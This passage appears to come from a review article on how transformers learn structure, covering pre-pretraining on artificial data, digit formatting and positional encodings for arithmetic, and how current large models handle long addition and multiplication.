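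The approach also works for language models of moderate size. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on artificial bracket languages before English. It reached the same loss with 33% fewer tokens than a model trained only on English. Attention heads that formed during the bracket training remained crucial to how the model processed syntax.

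Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained language models on grids of cells that change step by step. Each cell's next state depends on its neighbours, and every sequence follows a different randomly generated rule, which the model has to infer. A short phase of this training lowered perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6%. Resetting the attention weights afterwards did more damage than resetting any other part.

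The models that Lee and colleagues trained on these grids had 22 times as many induction heads as random networks did. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what came after it. This resembles association followed by a step to a neighbour, so the LEGO pair may be part of a more general mechanism. Lee and colleagues think the variety of rules makes memorization impractical and pushes the model towards general methods. This is close to Bubeck's argument about diverse data, although the variety of rules involves no human knowledge.

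They also tried initializing a model to match only simple statistics of trained weights, and it did worse than the grid training. This is evidence against the idea that a suitable range of values is enough, but not against mimicking, which installs whole attention patterns.

Training can erase an installed pattern, however. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, compared two ways of building a useful attention pattern into a small network. They either set the starting weights to produce the pattern, as mimicking does through training, or added it to the attention scores as a separate adjustable mask. In one test, the network saw three of the four possible inputs to a two-bit parity problem and had to predict the answer for the fourth. Networks with the pattern in their starting weights were wrong every time, as ordinary networks were, because training erased the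 pattern, while networks with the mask were always right. Setting the starting weights helped somewhat on a few other problems. It probably works better for LEGO, where both patterns are useful for every clause and training is therefore more likely to preserve them.

Two studies from autumn 2026 differ on whether pretraining on artificial data is worthwhile for large language models. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found that it still helped at 7 billion parameters and saved a 3-billion-parameter model at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary training. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text made little difference. The gains came only from artificial tasks that improved long-range retrieval, which they measured by having models repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text. They found no consistent link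 to grammar. Association heads find earlier occurrences of a word, so this result fits the LEGO team's account quite well.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, are more sceptical. They repeated one of the cellular-automaton experiments and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then changed the scale of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of the artificial data disappeared.

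With well-chosen starting weights, artificial data still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text to learn from, but not when it had a billion. When Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, models trained partly on artificial data never predicted new text better than models trained only on text. The models also began to lose what they had learned from the artificial data as soon as training on text began.

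Yamaguchi and colleagues relied on ten tests of abilities such as reading comprehension and did not vary the random starting weights, whereas Stern and colleagues relied mainly on text prediction. The largest model Stern and colleagues used had 881 million parameters. Nobody has yet checked whether the gains at 7 billion parameters would survive better random starting weights.

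## Arithmetic and the use of digit positions

The LEGO team gave every problem the same number of tokens so that position would not affect its results. In arithmetic, longer numbers normally take up more tokens, so length and position change together. Shen and colleagues studied this problem. Using 235 + 412 as an example, they argued that a transformer trained on short numbers ties each digit to a fixed position and so fails on longer numbers.

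The team used GPT2-small, a 124-million-parameter model that writes its answer one token at a time, from left to right. Each digit was a separate token. For multiplication, they trained it from random weights on 300,000 problems. For their main addition experiments, they fine-tuned the pretrained version on 120,000 sums. They tested 100 problems for each combination of lengths, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

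In 2023, even GPT-4 was bad at multiplying long numbers. When Bubeck's team asked it "What is a * b?", it got 98% of products right for two-digit numbers, 59% for three-digit numbers, 5% for four-digit numbers and none for five-digit numbers.

### Multiplication: making positions regular

The small models had to write each product without a scratchpad. For each training problem, the team picked the number of digits in each factor at random, from one to some maximum. They compared four ways of writing the same problem, with a # between the question and the answer.

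| Format | 73866 × 1001 as the model sees it | 4 by 4 digits (maximum 5) | 5 by 5 digits (maximum 5) | 10 by 10 digits (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 73866 × 1001 # 73939866 | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Reversed product | 73866 × 1001 # 66893937 | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| Padded | 73866 × 01001 # 0073939866 | 73% | 59% | 0% |
| Padded and reversed | 73866 × 01001 # 6689393700 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

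In the basic format, the multiplication sign is the sixth token if the first factor has five digits, but the third if it has two. The model has to find the sign before it can determine each digit's place value. Padding gives every factor five digits and every product ten, so the units digits of the factors are always tokens 5 and 11. The same rule then works for 6 × 7 and 73866 × 1001, and what the model learns from easy problems also applies to hard ones.

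Writing a product's digits in reverse order helps because carries move from right to left. The leftmost digit depends on the carries from all the columns to its right, so a model that writes it first has to do nearly the whole calculation before producing a token. If the model starts with the rightmost digit, it only has to multiply the last digits of the two factors.

With both changes and a maximum of 15 digits, the model multiplied two 12-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and two 15-digit numbers with 84% accuracy. It can't have memorized these products, since there are nearly 10³⁰ pairs of 15-digit numbers. But this is classical generalization rather than length generalization, because the training set included factors of every length up to 15 digits, the most the format can hold.

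The method largely failed when the team raised the maximum length of each factor to 20 digits. The model could still multiply an 18-digit number by a 3-digit one, but it got only 2% of 5-by-5-digit products right, and none when both factors had 6 or more digits. The training set still had 300,000 problems, now spread over 400 combinations of lengths instead of 225. Shen and colleagues had not tuned their settings and thought that more data or a better mix of lengths might help.

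The mix of lengths in the training problems matters. With a maximum of 10 digits, about 19% of the problems normally have a one-digit factor. When the team cut that share to about 8%, the model still got 97% of 10-by-10-digit products right. At about 4%, it got none of them right, and only 1% of 6-by-6-digit products. With no one-digit factors, it failed on 4-by-4-digit products too, despite the padding and reversal. Long multiplication consists of one-digit multiplications, and the model apparently needs some of those as separate training problems.

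Showing the model how the easy problem fits into the hard one helps even more. In one experiment without padding, the team replaced the second factor with its last digit in a third of the problems, which raised 5-by-5-digit accuracy from 2% to 17%. In another, they kept both factors but changed the multiplication sign to % in a third of the problems, to mean "multiply by the last digit only". Accuracy rose to 98%. But with a maximum of six digits, the model trained this way got no 6-by-6-digit products right.

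### Why another team's models could not multiply

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result. The team trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, and it got about 1% right. A 12-layer model did no better. Yet their format already had the advantages of padding and reversal, since every factor had four digits and they wrote all numbers in reverse.

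They traced the failure to the middle digits of the product. If a₀ and b₀ are the units digits of the factors, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on, then digit k of the product comes from a running total ĉₖ:

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

The digit is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10, and the carry rₖ is ĉₖ divided by 10, rounded down. The units digit needs one product of two digits, while the thousands digit needs four such products plus a carry that depends on six others. The models quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, then the third, and never learned the four in between.

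Either of two changes to the training solved the problem. In one, the researchers started the model with a scratchpad and deleted a few more of its tokens at each pass through the data until only the answer was left. This model got 100% right. Attention heads in its first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored their products at various tokens, and the second layer collected the products needed. In the other change, Bai and colleagues had two heads predict ĉₖ as an additional training target, and that model got 99% right.

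They concluded that ordinary training gets stuck because it does not lead the model to connect distant digits. But Shen and colleagues reached 100% on 4-by-4-digit products with ordinary training. The main difference is probably that their training set also contained short factors, since their model failed when they removed the one-digit factors. They also used nearly four times as many problems and trained for longer, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as adding short factors to the newer study's training set.

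In a March 2026 reply, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that multiplication does not require distant connections. Wei laid out binary numbers as a grid with the product of each pair of digits in its own cell, so that every remaining step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, applied repeatedly, learned the steps from numbers of up to 6 bits and made no errors in tests with up to 4,096 bits. Transformers learned the single step perfectly on the same grid but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

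The grid already contains all the digit products, so the network only has to add and carry. The network also trained on correct examples of each intermediate step. Still, the result supports the view that the way researchers write a problem largely determines how hard it is to learn.

### Addition: making positions unreliable

Padding makes position a reliable cue, which a model should not depend on if it will later be given longer numbers. To improve length generalization in addition, Shen and colleagues therefore made position less reliable.

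The basic format was a scratchpad with one step per digit. For 239 + 821, the model writes 0+9+1=10, then 1+3+2=6, then 0+2+8=10, and finally 1060, where the first number in each step is the carry. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, the model got every 10-digit sum right and every 11-digit sum wrong. On the 11-digit sums, it skipped digits and stopped after ten steps, the most any training example had.

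In the second format, the team inserted a space between any two characters with 30% probability, so that a digit's position in the text no longer showed which digit of the number it was. Accuracy rose to 99% at 11 digits but was only 9% at 12. In one failure, the model started its second step and then wrote only spaces.

The third format, the recursive scratchpad, repeats information instead. After adding the units, the model writes the digits it has yet to add, in reverse order (32 + 28), then the next step, and then the partial answer (60). The next two digits to add are therefore always the first digits of the numbers it has just written. This format reached 96% at 12 digits and 55% at 13. In the one published 13-digit failure, all 13 digit sums are correct, but the model dropped two digits when it copied the partial answer for the last time.

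The recursive scratchpad helped only when the team started from the pretrained model. With random starting weights, it gave no length generalization. Random spacing worked about equally well from either starting point. The recursive format requires a lot of copying, and pretraining on text may supply attention heads that are good at it, much as it did for LEGO.

### Removing positional encoding

The team also tried changing the model instead of the data, first on the simpler task of reversing the digits of a number, such as turning 12345 into 54321. When they deleted GPT2-small's positional encoding, it could handle numbers about two digits longer than before. It could still do the task without the encoding because each token in this kind of transformer attends only to earlier tokens, which gives the network some indirect information about order.

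Without positional encoding, a model trained from random weights did badly on numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 777777777, even at nine digits, presumably because it could not tell one 7 from another. The pretrained model was perfect on such numbers even at 16 digits.

Shen and colleagues addressed this by reserving part of each token's vector for a random tag, which they called a random embedding. They drew new tags for every pass through the data and again for testing, so the model could use the tags to tell one 7 from another but could not learn fixed positions from them. With these tags, a model trained from random weights on the basic addition scratchpad generalized about as far beyond 10 digits as the recursive scratchpad had allowed.

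### Sums inside a conversation

A sum in the middle of a sentence can start at any position, so a model that relies on fixed places should have trouble there even if the numbers are no longer than usual. To test this, the team had GPT-3.5 write conversations in which a student asks a teacher to add two numbers. About 12,200 of them used two- and three-digit numbers, and only 1,040 used longer ones. The team then added 120,000 correct sums, written either plainly or with random spaces between the numbers, and trained GPT2-small from random weights for 100 passes. These are the results for five-digit numbers:

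| Training data | Tested on | Usual positional encoding | No positional encoding | Random embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | Dialogue | 13% | 11% | 7% |
| Dialogue and plain sums | Dialogue | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| Dialogue and plain sums | Plain sums | 98% | 1% | 100% |
| Dialogue and spaced sums | Dialogue | 82% | 99% | 91% |
| Dialogue and spaced sums | Spaced sums | 100% | 27% | 100% |

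With the usual encoding, the model trained on plain sums could add five-digit numbers almost perfectly, but not when a student asked it to in conversation. The model trained on spaced sums could do both. The spaced sums also left out the plus and equals signs, however, so the improvement may not be due to spacing alone.

Removing positional encoding worked even better for addition in conversation, but it ruined performance on plain sums. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 91% halfway through training to 20%. Random embeddings were somewhat less accurate in conversation but avoided this instability. The team left to future work the task of building a single model that could do long multiplication, handle longer sums and add in conversation.

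### Telling the model which digits belong together

Later researchers took this diagnosis further by giving the model the information it needs, namely which digits have the same place value, instead of making position an unreliable cue.

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues put matching letters in front of the digits, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. They combined these hints with reversed numbers and a positional encoding based on the distance between tokens. Their best model, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right without a scratchpad. Without the letters, models trained on 10-digit numbers often used a digit next to the correct one when adding 11-digit numbers, which is good evidence for the 2023 diagnosis. Carrying was not the main difficulty, since errors were about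 as common without a carry as with one.

Zhou and colleagues also found that random spaces slightly helped models with two types of positional encoding but badly hurt models with a third type or with none. Their 100-digit result was fragile. Ten models that differed only in their random starting weights were all perfect on the lengths they had trained on but varied widely on longer sums, and the order of the training data also mattered. These findings are a reason to be careful with the 2023 figures, which include no measure of variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues credited the earlier paper with extending length by a factor of only 1.1, from 10 digits to 11, which ignores the recursive scratchpad's 96% at 12 digits. They also used 250 times as many training examples as the earlier paper.

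Two teams then independently built place value into the positional encoding. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues introduced Abacus embeddings, which restart the position count at the beginning of each number, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024). Numbers are written with the units digit first, so all the units digits get the same vector, as do all the tens digits. During training, the count starts from a random value between 1 and 100, so the model also learns to use the vectors it will need for longer numbers. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the best models reached 99% accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits. Reusing the same layers in a loop, as ALBERT does, contributed to this result.

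Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave digits with the same place value the same position number in both addends and the answer. Their models trained on up to 30 digits and got more than 95% of sums right at up to 200 digits, the longest they tested in that experiment. Models trained on only 10 digits could handle 70, compared with 12 for the recursive scratchpad. A single layer was enough, provided the team also used padding and reversed the answer. A six-layer model did slightly worse, and the team suspected that its extra capacity made it easier to learn a shortcut. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can't fully solve addition without positional information.

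Length generalization in multiplication is harder because both factors can grow. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), Cho, Cha and colleagues combined position coupling with a scratchpad. Their models, trained on factors of up to 10 digits, reached a median accuracy of at least 78.55% when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15. The same approach worked for adding up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits each, after training on at most 10 numbers of 10 digits. Shen and colleagues had trained a model to multiply 15-digit numbers without a scratchpad, but its training data included numbers of that length.

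All these encodings require the researcher to know in advance which digits belong together, which is easy for a sum and much harder for ordinary text. According to Ni's survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), methods such as Abacus embeddings are also often unusable on large models that have already been pretrained. More varied numerical training examples and written-out intermediate steps have been more reliable for these models.

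### How large models do now

Errors of position did not disappear with scale. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (February 2026) gave models from 2024 and 2025 sums of up to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Every model without access to code became less accurate as the numbers got longer. In 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, the model either shifted one number by a few places before adding or got a carry wrong in a column that added up to 9 or 10. Shifts were the more common kind for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

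GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, starting from the left. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Grouping therefore creates an alignment problem that Shen and colleagues avoided by making every digit its own token.

Newer models multiply far better than GPT-4 did. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. GPT-5.5 was 98.5% accurate, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 65.7%.

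Some recent models can also multiply longer numbers. In a June 2026 update to the informal test *LLM Mental Math* (2025), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 correctly answered all seven multiplication problems, five times each. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model was marked correct on that problem in May 2025, but that run used a rounded answer key, so a correct answer could have been counted as wrong.
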